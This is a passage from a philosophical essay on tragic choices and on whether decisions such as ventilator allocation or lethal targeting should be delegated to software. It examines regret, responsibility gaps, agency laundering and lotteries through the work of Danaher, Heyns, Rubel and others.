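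Defenders of the fourth premise could argue that people are less likely to feel each loss individually when they are responsible for many at once. In a 2013 report for the United Nations, Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a human being has to decide to use lethal force and so "internalize" the cost of each life lost. A medical director who reads that forty patients went without ventilators last month may regret it, but probably not as forty separate losses. The physician who chose A over B is thinking of one particular woman. Whether this difference matters depends on why anyone should carry the remainder, and there are at least four possible reasons. Regret may be the fitting response to what happened, it may show respect for the victim, it may keep people from making such choices lightly, or it may drive them to change the conditions that force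 the choice.

### Regret as the fitting response

Some feelings are appropriate whether or not they do any good. Grief at a friend's death is one. On this view, Walzer's leader ought to feel guilty even if nobody ever learns what he ordered, and a physician who let B die and went home cheerful would lack a feeling she ought to have, even though her choice was correct.

One objection is that the physician's suffering does nothing for B, who is dead, or for the daughter, who will never know about it. Walzer himself distrusted private anguish, partly because outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is sincere. He would have preferred a public penalty, but saw that there was usually nobody to impose one.

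Goetze's account suggests a better answer than insisting that regret is fitting. He thinks people take responsibility for harms that were not their fault because those harmed need someone to step forward, often with practical help, and because a harm that no one responds to seems to leave something unfinished. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, which considers the victim's side, also gives resentment and similar attitudes an important role in how victims make sense of what happened to them. On this account, the daughter needs acknowledgement, and the physician's pain is mostly a by-product of giving it sincerely. But if she discovered that the person who apologised had felt nothing, she could reasonably feel cheated. Some regret is therefore needed for a genuine apology, but it is hard to see what further suffering would add.

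A deeper problem with using this reason to support reservation is that even if someone who made the choice should feel regret, it does not follow that someone should have made it. A person who breaks a promise should regret it, but that gives nobody a reason to break one. If no one at the bedside chose between A and B, then no one there has a choice of their own to regret, and the absence of agent-regret is not a failing.

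A defender might reply that the remainder is B's unmet claim, which exists however the hospital makes the choice. But B's claim was on the hospital, so the people who run it can regret having failed her.

Agamemnon's case is different because his daughter had a claim on him in particular, as her father, and he could not have escaped it by asking an oracle to choose. The same would be true of a mother with two children in kidney failure who could give a kidney to only one of them. If she let a matching program decide and felt that the decision was no longer hers, each child might fairly complain that she had left the choice to something else. A physician who meets A and B for the first time on the night of the shortage owes them a great deal, but not a choice made personally.

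### Respect for the person who loses

Writers on autonomous weapons have developed the idea of respect furthest. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defended the widespread moral aversion to such weapons by arguing that machines cannot make moral judgements or act for moral reasons. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Christian writers on just war have shared this concern with motive since Augustine, asking soldiers for a proper state of mind as well as lawful conduct.

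Two of the three philosophers later admitted a difficulty. As Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, put it, the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, anyone who cares about motives should welcome their replacement. The same holds at the bedside. A physician might favour A because A will probably live, or because A reminds her of her brother. A survival score has no such motives. (It may reproduce favouritism in the records that engineers trained it on, which is a serious fault but a different one.)

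Skerker and colleagues therefore offer an argument that does not depend on how well people behave. It concerns volunteer soldiers on opposing sides of a war.

1. Each soldier has a right that others not kill him. By enlisting, he gives up part of that right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gains the same permission against them. (No soldier says this aloud. It is a model of what accepting the role involves.)
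2. Only a being that can have moral duties can hold such a permission.
3. Having moral duties requires appreciating the value of human life. People learn this from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die, and then recognising that other people's lives matter to them in the same way.
4. An autonomous weapon has no such appreciation, so soldiers cannot give up their right to it.
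5. An officer who sends the weapon to choose and kill its own targets therefore wrongs them, even if a human soldier could permissibly have killed the same people.

They compare the officer to an accountant whose client has let him see her financial records. That permission does not entitle him to send the records to another firm. They would object in the same way to an army of trained dogs, of children, or of people who enjoy killing. They take no stand on whether the objection outweighs the lives that autonomous weapons might save, and one of the three does not share the intuition that a robot is a worse killer than a terrorist.

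Skerker and colleagues connect duty with bearing the weight of a choice when they describe a being with duties as having "the capacity to suffer over the decision to take a life". Many people who make such decisions feel little, and Skerker and colleagues grant that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. They reply that the soldier needs only to have the capacity, not to exercise it. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he can still grapple with what he has done. He doesn't need to know their biographies, only that they are human beings whose lives have the same value as his own.

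This reply preserves the claim about respect but considerably weakens the rest of the argument. B may be treated with respect if the person deciding could have grieved for her. But if nobody actually feels the remainder, nobody carries it, and an unused capacity for regret does not restrain anyone or change anything. The remark about biographies also weakens the appeal to numbers, since a medical director who adopts an allocation rule can know that each patient who goes without will be a human being of equal value.

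The argument is hard to apply to ventilators. A soldier needs special permission to shoot someone, because shooting people is normally a grave wrong, but a hospital doesn't need patient B's permission to give an unused ventilator to patient A. If B is already on the ventilator and the staff take it away because A has better prospects, B can say that they have done something to her. Even then, Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple weapon is only the means by which a person kills, and they object only to machines sophisticated enough to count as choosing the target. A survival score looks like a simple tool of this sort, and the people who run the hospital have the required capacity.

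Heyns also argues that grave decisions call for a meeting between the person who decides and the person affected. He points out that legal systems around the world are reluctant to try defendants in their absence. The comparison has some force, and many patients would want a physician to look at them before anyone withheld a ventilator. But much of the value of attending one's trial is being able to speak, and a patient in respiratory failure is often unconscious. The hospital could give the daughter that chance by having a clinician hear her and correct any mistaken information before the software runs.

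### The cost as a restraint

People who dread a choice have a motive to avoid having to make it. Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have the power of life and death over humans. Part of his argument is that people are more careful about war when they feel the toll of killing. He gives the example of the two World Wars, after which the people who had personally made the central military decisions set up the United Nations, and nearly 70 years then passed without a global war.

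This is weak evidence. People also made all the decisions that led from the first of those wars to the second, and nuclear weapons are an obvious alternative explanation for what came after. The psychological claim is still plausible when the person can decline to act, as when a commander who is troubled by a strike can call it off.

The physician at the ventilator cannot decline in that way, because both patients would die if she did nothing. But her dread might make her slower to accept that there is only one ventilator. She might telephone other hospitals, or ask whether a recovering patient could come off a machine a day early. If software makes the choice in seconds and nobody feels any dread, the staff may stop looking for another ventilator. This is a reason to have a human decide at the bedside, although the hospital could get some of the same benefit by requiring two people to confirm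 that they have searched before anyone runs the software. Dread can also do harm, since a physician may put off the choice until both patients are sicker, or leave the ventilator with whoever arrived first to avoid choosing.

Other people's reactions add to the burden of choosing. Vallor and Vierkant draw on philosophers who regard responsible agency as a skill, like mountain biking, rather than a fixed trait. People maintain it through practice and through how others respond to them. When a patient shows that she feels betrayed by a wrong diagnosis, the clinician may become more careful and consult colleagues more often, but such reactions have no effect on a survival score.

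Vallor and Vierkant add the condition that the reactions must be appropriate, but this condition is hard to apply to tragic choices. The physician who chose A made no mistake. If B's daughter shouts at her, it is unclear what the physician should learn. She might learn to explain herself sooner and more gently, but she might also learn to favour patients whose relatives are likely to shout.

The objection that many deciders feel little is most damaging to the claim that feeling the weight of a choice restrains them, and pointing out that they are capable of feeling more does not answer it. A physician who has made the same choice 40 times may feel much less than she did at first, and the restraint would then be weakest in the hospitals where such choices are most common. If Schiavi's "crescendo effect" is typical, the feeling instead grows with repetition, but that would not obviously improve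 her fortieth decision.

### Pressure to change the conditions

Someone who has had to choose between two patients has a strong motive to address whatever caused the scarcity, such as a budget, a failed supplier or a slow response to an epidemic, so that nobody has to make that choice again. Heyns makes a similar point about war. He warns that a state able to eliminate troublemakers anywhere by pressing a button may attend only to the symptoms of a conflict and neglect the slower, mostly non-military work of dealing with its causes. He also observes that human soldiers are capable of depravity but sometimes show grace and compassion beyond what the law requires, and he fears that replacing them with machines built to meet the legal minimum would mean giving up hope of a better world.

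A smoothly running allocation system could have a comparable effect in a hospital. Ventilators would go to the patients with the best scores, the system would report no difficulties, and managers might come to treat the shortage as normal. But the system would also keep a better record than any physician could, because it could list every patient who went without a ventilator and estimate how many would have lived with one. That list could be strong evidence for a budget committee, but only if somebody cared enough to present it.

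That somebody could be B's daughter or the medical director rather than the person who chose. The director's position is closer to that of Goetze's engineers, since she has the authority to alter the system and the standing to argue for more equipment. A bedside physician who has no say over purchasing is closer to the airline desk agent. She may feel the loss more keenly than anyone else and still be unable to do anything about its causes. Schiavi does not claim that moral residue turns clinicians into reformers, and a physician worn down by it may leave.

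The desire for change is therefore a good reason to make sure that people with power over the supply feel the harm the shortage causes. It supports reserving the choice of rule for them, and perhaps making them witness some of the consequences. It is a much weaker reason to have a human decide each case.

### Using the physician's distress

A hospital that kept physicians in charge of these choices to promote restraint or reform would be relying on their distress to benefit other people. That comes uncomfortably close to treating the physicians merely as a means, which Kant held nobody should do.

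Medicine is full of distressing work, and physicians take it on knowingly. A surgeon who loses a patient may be distressed by it for years, and nobody concludes that the hospital wronged her by employing her. But the hospital needed her to operate, and her distress was a side effect. In the case at issue, the survival score is at least as good as the physician's judgement. If the hospital prefers that the physician make the choice only because it will hurt her, then the hospital intends her distress.

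This objection applies to the appeals to restraint and reform, which also depend most on what deciders actually feel, but not to every version of the argument. Someone who believes that B is owed a decision by a being capable of caring about her would be content if the physician did not suffer. Nobody is using the mother with two sick children, since the claims on her are her own.

Consent would help. A hospital could ask for volunteers, tell them why it wanted a human to decide, and let them stop when they wanted to. It could also ask more of those who have more control. Walzer's leader sought office and knew roughly what it might involve. A health minister or a hospital's chief executive has likewise accepted a post with real influence over how many ventilators there are, and it seems fair to ask them to sit with the families of patients who went without one. Asking a junior physician on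 a night shift to bear that weight is much harder to justify.

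## The argument for taking the weight off people

A junior physician might fairly ask why she has to choose between A and B at three in the morning when software would choose at least as well. Danaher generalizes such complaints into an argument with three claims.

1. Moral choices are often tragic, and every way of settling a tragic choice leaves a moral remainder.
2. People cope with tragic choices by denying the tragedy, delegating the choice or taking responsibility for it. Each strategy has benefits and costs, and none is ideal.
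3. Autonomous machines lower the cost of delegating. This gives people some reason to delegate more often and to welcome the responsibility gaps that follow.

The third claim is the unusual one, because most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them or show that they don't exist, whereas Danaher thinks some of them do good.

Danaher understands tragic choices very broadly, so his argument covers far more than decisions about ventilators. For example, he sees a moral conflict that does not go away when someone gives money to a deworming charity, because the same money cannot go to a local charity for homeless people, whose suffering continues as a result. He also thinks most decisions about how to share out scarce public resources are tragic.

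### Denying, delegating and taking responsibility

Danaher calls denying the tragedy "illusionism". For example, people who say they care about the climate still take international flights, and they avoid thinking about the two together. He counts philosophical arguments that true dilemmas don't exist as a sophisticated form of the same habit. This is a little unfair, because if those arguments are correct, there is no illusion. Illusionism keeps people cheerful and lets them act, whereas someone who dwelt on every regret might never decide anything. But it gives people a reason to stay ignorant, and it is fragile. A physician can tell herself that B would have died anyway, but this may stop working by the fourth or fifth patient like B.

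Delegation moves the burden to someone who may be better able to bear it. It can also settle disputes. Danaher borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that legal authorities serve people by weighing moral reasons on their behalf. For example, two farmers agree that they should divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair, so they ask an arbitrator to draw the boundary. If she told them only to divide the field fairly, she would not help them.

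Some of the harm from delegating a choice falls on whoever receives it. Danaher gives the example of the thousands of people Facebook employs to review disturbing posts, who suffer from seeing them so that everyone else doesn't have to. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to work out for themselves what is right.

Taking responsibility, which Danaher calls responsibilisation, means making the choice oneself and living with the consequences. It is honest about the tragedy and exercises moral judgement, but it exposes the person to distress and unfair blame. Onlookers who would have saved B may condemn the physician for saving A, as if she could have avoided a death. New technology adds to the risk of unfair blame. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human user of an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little power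 to prevent.

### What a machine changes

If a hospital refers the choice between A and B to a triage committee, the committee's members may suffer the distress instead of the physician. Danaher's central point is that delegating the choice to software, which feels no distress, relieves the physician without shifting the burden to another person.

Delegating the choice takes the weight off the staff only if people accept that nobody had to take responsibility for it. If the hospital delegates the choice and then blames a manager for B's death, the weight has only moved to the manager. Danaher thinks the relief comes mainly from what people expect beforehand. Once the staff and the public agree that choosing is not the staff's job, there is no basis for blaming the staff afterwards.

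Danaher claims only that delegating tragic choices to machines is sometimes good. The system must be reliable and must engage with the conflicting moral claims, so an accurate survival score might not qualify if it ignores a competing claim of fairness to disabled patients. People must also keep enough hard choices for themselves to maintain their moral skill, and he thinks the right balance will differ between societies and individuals. Hospitals have a practical reason to maintain that skill, since their staff will have to choose when the software fails. The machine must also not suffer. Danaher thinks it safe to assume that present systems don't, and his argument would not apply to one that did.

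The Facebook reviewers are an imperfect example because much of their distress comes from what they have to watch, and software that removes a video before anyone sees it would spare them that. Software that allocates ventilators does not spare anyone the sight of B dying. A nurse still cares for her, and somebody still has to phone her daughter. The staff are spared only the thought that one of them chose this, and it would take surveys and interviews to find out how much of their distress comes from that thought. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Danaher's paper for Jotwell in 2022, suggests that the argument could also cover drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage. Her extension has the same problem, since footage reviewers mostly watch, while drone operators also choose.

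### Whether responsibility harms the person who has it

Danaher's case depends largely on how it feels to choose and on how other people react. A physician who slept soundly after B's death, and whom nobody blamed, would gain little from delegating the choice. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) offer another reason to automate. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing makes a person's life go worse, even if she never feels guilty and nobody finds out.

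Mainz and colleagues imagine a government that must decide which applicants qualify for financial aid. It can employ officials or use an AI system. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, and a mistake can deny someone money that she has a right to. Many people would prefer the officials because somebody could then be held responsible, and Mainz and colleagues agree that this counts in the officials' favour. But when an official makes such a mistake, two bad things happen: the applicant goes without her money, and the official wrongs her. They assume for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, so when the AI system makes the same mistake, the applicant goes without her money but no person has wronged her. The government therefore has a reason to choose the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

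Wrongdoers can face punishment, lost friends and a guilty conscience. Mainz and colleagues argue that being a wrongdoer is bad for a person even without these, using an example adapted from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. A hospital telephones a parent to say that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, have the same severe injuries after a fight. One attacked the other, who was defending herself. The parent should hope, for Anna's sake, that Anna was not the attacker. She should still hope this if the camera footage is corrupted, neither Anna nor Dora remembers the fight, and nobody will ever know who started it. In the last version Anna and Dora both die, so the parent can no longer be worried that a violent character will get Anna into trouble later. Mainz and colleagues think that her hope is reasonable even then.

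The example is persuasive about attacks, although some of the parent's hope may concern what sort of person Anna was rather than how well her life went. It is harder to apply to a tragic choice. Suppose instead that Anna is one of two physicians on duty, and that one of them had to choose between A and B and did so carefully and correctly. Her mother may well hope that it was the colleague. But if neither physician remembers the night and nobody will ever blame either of them, it is difficult to say what the mother would still be hoping to avoid, since Anna would not have attacked or cheated anyone.

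This part of the argument therefore applies to tragic choices that people make well only if Tessman is right that the best available act can still be a wrong. If she is, killing her patients made Dr Santana's life worse, even though it was the better option, and a machine that made the choice could have spared her that. Anyone who rejects Tessman's view can still accept the familiar point from Mainz and colleagues that it is bad for a person when others hold her responsible, whether or not she deserves it. For tragic choices, though, Danaher had already said something close to this.

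The argument does apply to physicians who choose badly. To distinguish their view from Danaher's, Mainz and colleagues describe two racist recruiters who reject black applicants, one who enjoys it and one who no longer cares. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any burden, yet on this account, replacing them with software would improve the recruiters' own lives. A physician who favours patients like herself would benefit in the same way. This is a reason to automate choices that people often make wrongly, whether or not those choices are tragic.

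One objection is that people also benefit from being responsible for right decisions, and automation removes that benefit. Mainz and colleagues reply that wrong decisions may matter more than right ones. If each correct decision were worth 10 to the person who makes it and each wrong one −10, a recruiter who judges two applications correctly would score 20, the same as one who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. Yet most people would rather be the first recruiter. Even with equal weights, they add, people can be better off leaving decisions to machines. If people decide correctly only 4 times in 10, the expected value of each decision to the person making it is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −10) = −2, compared with 0 if a machine decides and nobody is responsible.

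The same arithmetic counts against automation when people usually choose well. A physician who is right 8 times in 10 has an expected value of 6 for each decision, which she loses if software takes over. Automation would leave her better off only if a wrong choice were more than four times as bad for her as a correct choice is good.

Mainz and colleagues also consider whether it is paternalistic to take decisions away from doctors for their own good. They accept that a physician could feel insulted, and that this might be enough to rule out automation. They claim only to have found one reason for automation among many. The objection is much weaker if the hospital asks its physicians first, because some may be glad to give up these choices even if they would resent losing the rest of their work.

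### Sparing soldiers

The philosopher Erich Riesen makes a similar argument about war in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. He starts from Bradley Strawser's defense of drones, which holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. A drone pilot in Nevada faces almost no such risk, but Riesen extends the principle to psychological harm and to what he calls moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable for something terrible. If engineers could build an autonomous weapon that obeys the laws of war as reliably as human-operated drones do, Riesen thinks armies would have strong moral reasons to use it, because fewer young people would have to make decisions about killing. He claims that these reasons count heavily against banning the weapons now, but not that they outweigh every objection.

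Unlike Danaher, who thinks responsibility would disappear, he expects it to move from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers and the international bodies that decide how much error is tolerable, and he welcomes this. When a reader asked whether the designers would feel the guilt instead, as some people who worked on the atomic bomb did, he replied that many people would share it and each would feel less.

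Riesen imagines a proposed drone strike on a house containing three terrorist leaders and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders votes. If both would make the same mistaken decision to strike, he prefers the panel, because nobody on it would be culpable for the whole mistake. He compares culpability to pain. One person feeling 100 units of pain is worse than 100 people feeling one unit each, because the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of culpability equals the square of a person's share. One commander bearing all 11 units would then suffer 121 units of badness, compared with a total of 11 for 11 panel members bearing one unit each.

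Culpability may not divide like this. If 11 people plan a murder together, each is fully guilty of murder. A panel of 11 could then produce 11 culpable people instead of one. Riesen also argues that spreading responsibility might make a drone pilot less careful but cannot affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. But it could affect the weapon's behavior through the people who design and test it, who may become less careful if they expect to bear only a small share of the blame.

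People who make a tragic choice carefully and correctly have regret but no culpability to share. Riesen thinks that sharing responsibility also protects people's mental health, but he calls this a hunch that needs evidence. If he is right, a hospital could get some of that benefit from a committee, without any software. Danaher prefers a machine because the committee's members would still bear some of the weight.

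### Whether delegating removes responsibility

Di Nucci, whose book *The Control Paradox* (2021) Danaher discusses, denies that anyone can get rid of responsibility by delegating. In Danaher's version of his example, a hospital's managers must divide money between treatments for different illnesses. They hand the decision to a machine, and the result is bad. They would have been responsible if they had decided themselves, and it is hard to see why using a machine should change that. A manufacturer that supplied faulty software may also be responsible, but this does not reduce the managers' responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) illustrates Di Nucci's view with a weighted lottery for scarce hospital resources. Clinicians who have software run the lottery are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board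 with the same weights.

Danaher agrees that the managers are responsible for deciding to delegate. But he thinks there is some moral distance between that decision and the allocation itself, as there is between the farmers' decision to use an arbitrator and the boundary she draws. The farmers may be blameless for going to arbitration even if she draws a poor boundary.

The comparison supports his argument less than it might seem. The farmers no longer have to answer for the boundary because the arbitrator does, and either of them can ask her for reasons. When the hospital uses software, no one is in her position to answer for the decision and explain it. B also did not agree to the arrangement, as the farmers did when they chose arbitration.

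Still, Danaher is right that delegation changes what the managers must answer for. The clinicians who throw darts must explain why they used a board and how they chose the weights, but they cannot give a further reason for where the dart landed. Similarly, managers who adopt automatic allocation are responsible for a rule decision and its foreseeable results, including the deaths of patients like B, but they made no case decision between A and B that they could explain. Di Nucci's argument shows that they remain responsible for the allocation, but not that they are responsible in the same way as a physician who compared the two patients.

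Danaher also says that people who appreciate how tragic these choices are should be slow to blame anyone for delegating them. That is good advice about how harshly to judge the managers, but they could still be responsible.

### Whether anyone should be responsible for a tragic outcome

Danaher's boldest reply to Di Nucci is that the managers arguably should not have been responsible even if they had made the allocation themselves. He thinks it is often unfair to expect someone to take responsibility for a choice with no clearly correct answer, or to blame or punish her for how it turns out. If so, delegating the choice would not remove any responsibility the managers should have had. He hopes machines could disrupt the habit of demanding responsibility in such cases.

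Danaher is right that a physician who chose carefully does not deserve blame, but that is equally true if she never delegates. If blame is unfair, the obvious remedy is to stop blaming physicians, give them legal protection and tell them they did nothing wrong. There is also no responsibility gap on Himmelreich's definition, so Danaher would be welcoming a gap that, by his own account, does not exist.

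He could answer that the gap is practical. People go on blaming physicians, and physicians go on feeling guilty, whatever philosophers tell them, and a machine might change that. But this is a prediction about how people will react, and they may also react in the opposite way. B's daughter might be angrier with a hospital in which nobody chose than with a physician who did her best.

A choice with no right answer can also be made in a wrong way. If A and B have equal claims and the physician picks A because A's family gave her money, she is to blame, although picking A was permissible. The same is true of a manager who buys the survival score from his brother-in-law without testing it. Nobody can conclude that people deserve to be free of blame without asking how they decided, so they must first be answerable for the decision. This matters more on Danaher's broad understanding of tragic choices,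 because almost any official who cut a budget could otherwise claim to be exempt from blame.

The argument is also in tension with Danaher's first claim, because if even the best choice leaves something owed to B or her family, somebody presumably owes it. Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious and unexpected harm from delegated choices without holding any individual liable. B's death was not unexpected in the relevant sense, since the hospital knew that some patients would go without. Even if a fund did cover her death, it might help a family that lost its income, but it could not give the daughter an explanation or an apology.

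Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, gives a more exact way to decide such cases. He agrees with Danaher that a gap may exist without anyone needing to fill it. He proposes that somebody should fill a gap if

1. it arises where there is a threat of more than trivial harm,
2. it is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to allow it,
3. someone can do something about the harm,
4. doing so would achieve one of the things that responsibility is for, such as blame, compensation or apology,
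5. there are reasons to call on a particular person to do it, and
6. nothing else would achieve the same good.

In the case of B's death, these conditions give different results for different goods. If the choice was made carefully, no one is to blame. An insurance fund could pay compensation, so under the sixth condition no particular person has to pay it. An apology has to come from a person, such as the medical director. On this approach, the hospital could spare the physician the choice and still require the director to meet the daughter.

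Lang and colleagues use Danaher's word, responsibilisation, for nearly the opposite proposal. They think clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their employers should voluntarily share responsibility for harms for which none of them is strictly to blame. Each would carry some of the weight that Danaher hoped to remove, but no one person would be made a scapegoat. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system with a better record than his own. The system is wrong, and a patient who might have lived dies. Sharing responsibility seems less urgent when the system worked as intended and one patient was bound to lose, though the family's need for a response may be just as great.

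### Agency laundering

An organisation could also exploit Danaher's argument to avoid awkward questions. Agency laundering means hiding one's own responsibility for an outcome by routing the decision through a technology or process. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define it precisely. A person or organisation launders its agency if

1. it is morally responsible for some matter,
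2. it gives a process, person or other entity a causal role in that matter,
3. it presents this process or person as having relevant merits, such as neutrality or reliability,
4. it thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself, and
5. it therefore fails to account properly for what it is responsible for.

Their main example, which doesn't involve computers, is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without annoying the people who teach it. He gives the decision to a committee whose members he knows will vote as he wishes, and when the teachers complain, he tells them that the committee decided. In a second version, he expects any committee to abolish the subject but appoints one because he believes the department should be governed democratically. The outcome is the same, but here he has laundered nothing, because he only has to account for appointing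 the committee.

Rubel and colleagues find the same wrong in Houston, Texas, where the school district used software scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but pupils' progress is a poor measure of how well an individual teacher has taught. The district told teachers they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, when the scores did not show this. The teachers could not effectively challenge the real basis of the decision.

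Danaher replies that laundering matters only if somebody ought to take responsibility for the choice, and he has argued that nobody should for tragic choices. This is a weak reply, because Rubel and colleagues define the wrong as preventing people from getting an account, and people can have a right to an account of a tragic choice. Suppose a medical director wants to keep elderly patients off ventilators, so he buys scoring software that he knows will do this and tells families it is neutral. The shortage is real and every option is tragic, but he has still deceived the families about why their relatives went without ventilators.

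Danaher's other reply is better. Before delegating anything, he says, an institution should ask openly whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits justify the loss of human agency. A hospital that did this would resemble the democratic head of department. Rubel and colleagues accept a similar case, in which an agency replaces arbitrary human assessments with software and openly acknowledges the software's biases. The agency must account for its decision to use the software, which it has not concealed. But Danaher's reply also leaves somebody answerable for the rule. This is hard to reconcile with his further suggestion that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable because it does not make the trade-offs explicit, since people cannot properly debate a rule whose trade-offs they cannot see.

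Claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering agency. Rubel and colleagues imagine a company that sells a learning toy without testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If a child gets hurt and the company says nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn, it uses the toy's opacity to hide its failure to test. A hospital could misuse Danaher's argument in the same way, by calling B's death an unavoidable tragedy when its managers had cancelled an order for more ventilators.

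An organisation can use a person as well as a machine to obscure its own role in a decision. Rubel and colleagues point out that this can happen when an organisation puts a person into an automated process without giving her the time or training to affect it. A hospital that gives a physician ninety seconds to approve each allocation, and later tells families that a physician decided, may be laundering its agency through her. The worry about laundering is therefore no reason to prefer a human who decides in name only to openly acknowledged automation.

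### Regret that delegation leaves in place

Tuvida, in *Beyond Moral Regret* (2026), argues that none of Danaher's three ways of coping is adequate on its own. He considers a physician with one intensive-care bed left and several critically ill patients. If she denies the dilemma, she deceives herself and will be unprepared for the next one. If she leaves the choice to a triage system, she remains responsible for the patient who dies and only hides this from herself. If she takes total responsibility, she may come to blame herself for things she could not have prevented, and burn out.

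Danaher could accept much of this, since he also recommends a mixture. Tuvida adds that delegation tends to push responsibility down to people with less authority. This is a stronger objection to human delegates than to software, which feels no regret, but it still applies to the nurses and junior doctors who have to carry out an automatic allocation and talk to the families. His claim that the delegating physician remains responsible is plausible if she decided to use the system, but much less so if the hospital adopted it before she arrived.

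Tuvida's deeper disagreement with Danaher is about regret. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we become responsible to another person when we meet them, without expecting anything in return, and that we can never fully meet this responsibility. On this view, the physician's regret expresses her continuing obligation to the patient she could not save, so she has no reason to want to lose it entirely. To make the regret bearable, Tuvida suggests that she can do more than duty requires, for example by giving palliative care or staying with the patient so that he does not die alone. He also notes the objection that many health workers did such things during the pandemic and could still feel regret.

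None of this requires the physician to have made the choice. She could sit with B after an automatic allocation too, and might find it easier if she had not been the one who gave the ventilator to A.

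## Judgement, fixed rules and lotteries when no option is right

The arguments about responsibility, regret and relief have mostly assumed that the survival score is at least as good as the physician's judgement. It is unclear what that could mean if A and B have equal claims, because there is then no right answer for either the software or the physician to find. The software's accuracy therefore seems to be no reason to delegate the choice, nor the physician's skill a reason to reserve it for her, and on this reasoning the hospital might as well toss a coin.

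### When accuracy matters

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for each of 1,000 pairs of patients, and any patient who goes without one dies. In every pair, one patient has a 62 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator and the other has a 60 per cent chance. Always treating the patient with the better chance saves about 620 people, while tossing a coin for each pair saves about 610 (310 of the stronger patients and 300 of the weaker). If the chances are instead 80 and 40 per cent, always treating the stronger patient saves about 800 people, while tossing a coin saves about 600.

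All of these choices are tragic, because 1,000 patients go without a ventilator whatever the hospital does. Accuracy matters far more in the second set of pairs than in the first. If a decider picks the likelier survivor in a fraction *q* of the pairs, and the two chances of survival are *h* (higher) and *l* (lower), the expected number of survivors is

1,000 × [*l* + *q*(*h* − *l*)].

Suppose that a physician picks the patient with the better chance of survival 70 per cent of the time and the software does so 90 per cent of the time. A coin would do so 50 per cent of the time. If the two patients' chances are 62 and 60 per cent, switching from the physician to the software raises the number of survivors per 1,000 choices from 614 to 618. If the chances are 80 and 40 per cent, the number rises from 680 to 760.

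The puzzle therefore arises only when claims are equal or nobody can compare them, though it nearly arises when they are close. Ten extra survivors in 1,000 pairs still matter, and someone who counts only lives will prefer 620 to 610. But a hospital can rarely be sure which of two closely matched patients has the better chance. If it estimated their chances from past records, it would need roughly 4,800 records of patients like each one before a difference of two percentage points was twice its standard error. A difference of 40 points would require only about ten of each.

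Being unable to compare two claims is different from finding them closely matched. Suppose a health authority can afford either a hospice or a unit for premature babies, and its members cannot say that either matters more. If the hospice then became slightly cheaper, they would probably be no nearer to a decision, but if the two options had been exactly equal, the lower price would have settled it. Even if software could predict very well what each would achieve, the authority would still have to decide how much weight to give the comfort of dying people against the survival of infants.

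### How much to supply and who gets it

Calabresi and Bobbitt (1978), in *Tragic choices*, separated a society's decision about how much of a scarce good to produce from its decision about who gets it. A physician with one ventilator faces only the second decision, and so does any software that replaces her. Somebody else decided how many ventilators to buy, usually without knowing which patients would die as a result. New technology creates more such decisions, since no hospital had to ration ventilators before they were invented. A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews noted in 1978 that the better societies become at producing new goods, the more scarcity they are likely to face.

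Calabresi and Bobbitt compared several ways of deciding who gets a scarce good. In a market, no official has to say whose life matters more, but poor people die because they can't pay. A government can soften this by giving everyone equal purchasing power for the good, but it then has to decide what counts as equal for people with different needs. A political body can weigh need and merit and answer to the public for its decision, but it has to say openly that some people will go without. A lottery treats everyone alike, including a patient who will almost certainly die anyway. Societies may also rely on custom, with doctors following their usual practice and nobody announcing a rule. This spares everyone an explicit choice, but it can hide unfair treatment for a long time.

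Since every method violates some value that people hold, Calabresi and Bobbitt did not expect a society to settle on one permanently. People adopt a method because it protects a value that the last one neglected. After some years its failings become familiar and hard to bear, and people change methods again. A hospital might begin by leaving ventilators to physicians' discretion, replace this with a published rule after a newspaper reports favouritism, and soften the rule after disabled patients object. Changing methods like this may be the best available way to respect several values that no single method can satisfy at once, even if the history looks confused.

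Automatic allocation fits more than one of these descriptions. If a public committee debated the rule and wrote it down, the software carries out a political decision. If engineers trained the software to imitate physicians' past choices, it continues the physicians' customs, including any they would have been ashamed to state.

### Lotteries

Danaher distinguishes reasoned delegation, in which someone or something else weighs the considerations, from random delegation, such as tossing a coin. The legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, whom he discusses, think institutions should often use lotteries when competing interests seem equally weighty and time is short. In Danaher's example, three sailors are on a raft that will sink under their combined weight, but two may survive if one goes overboard. Drawing lots is quick, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth least.

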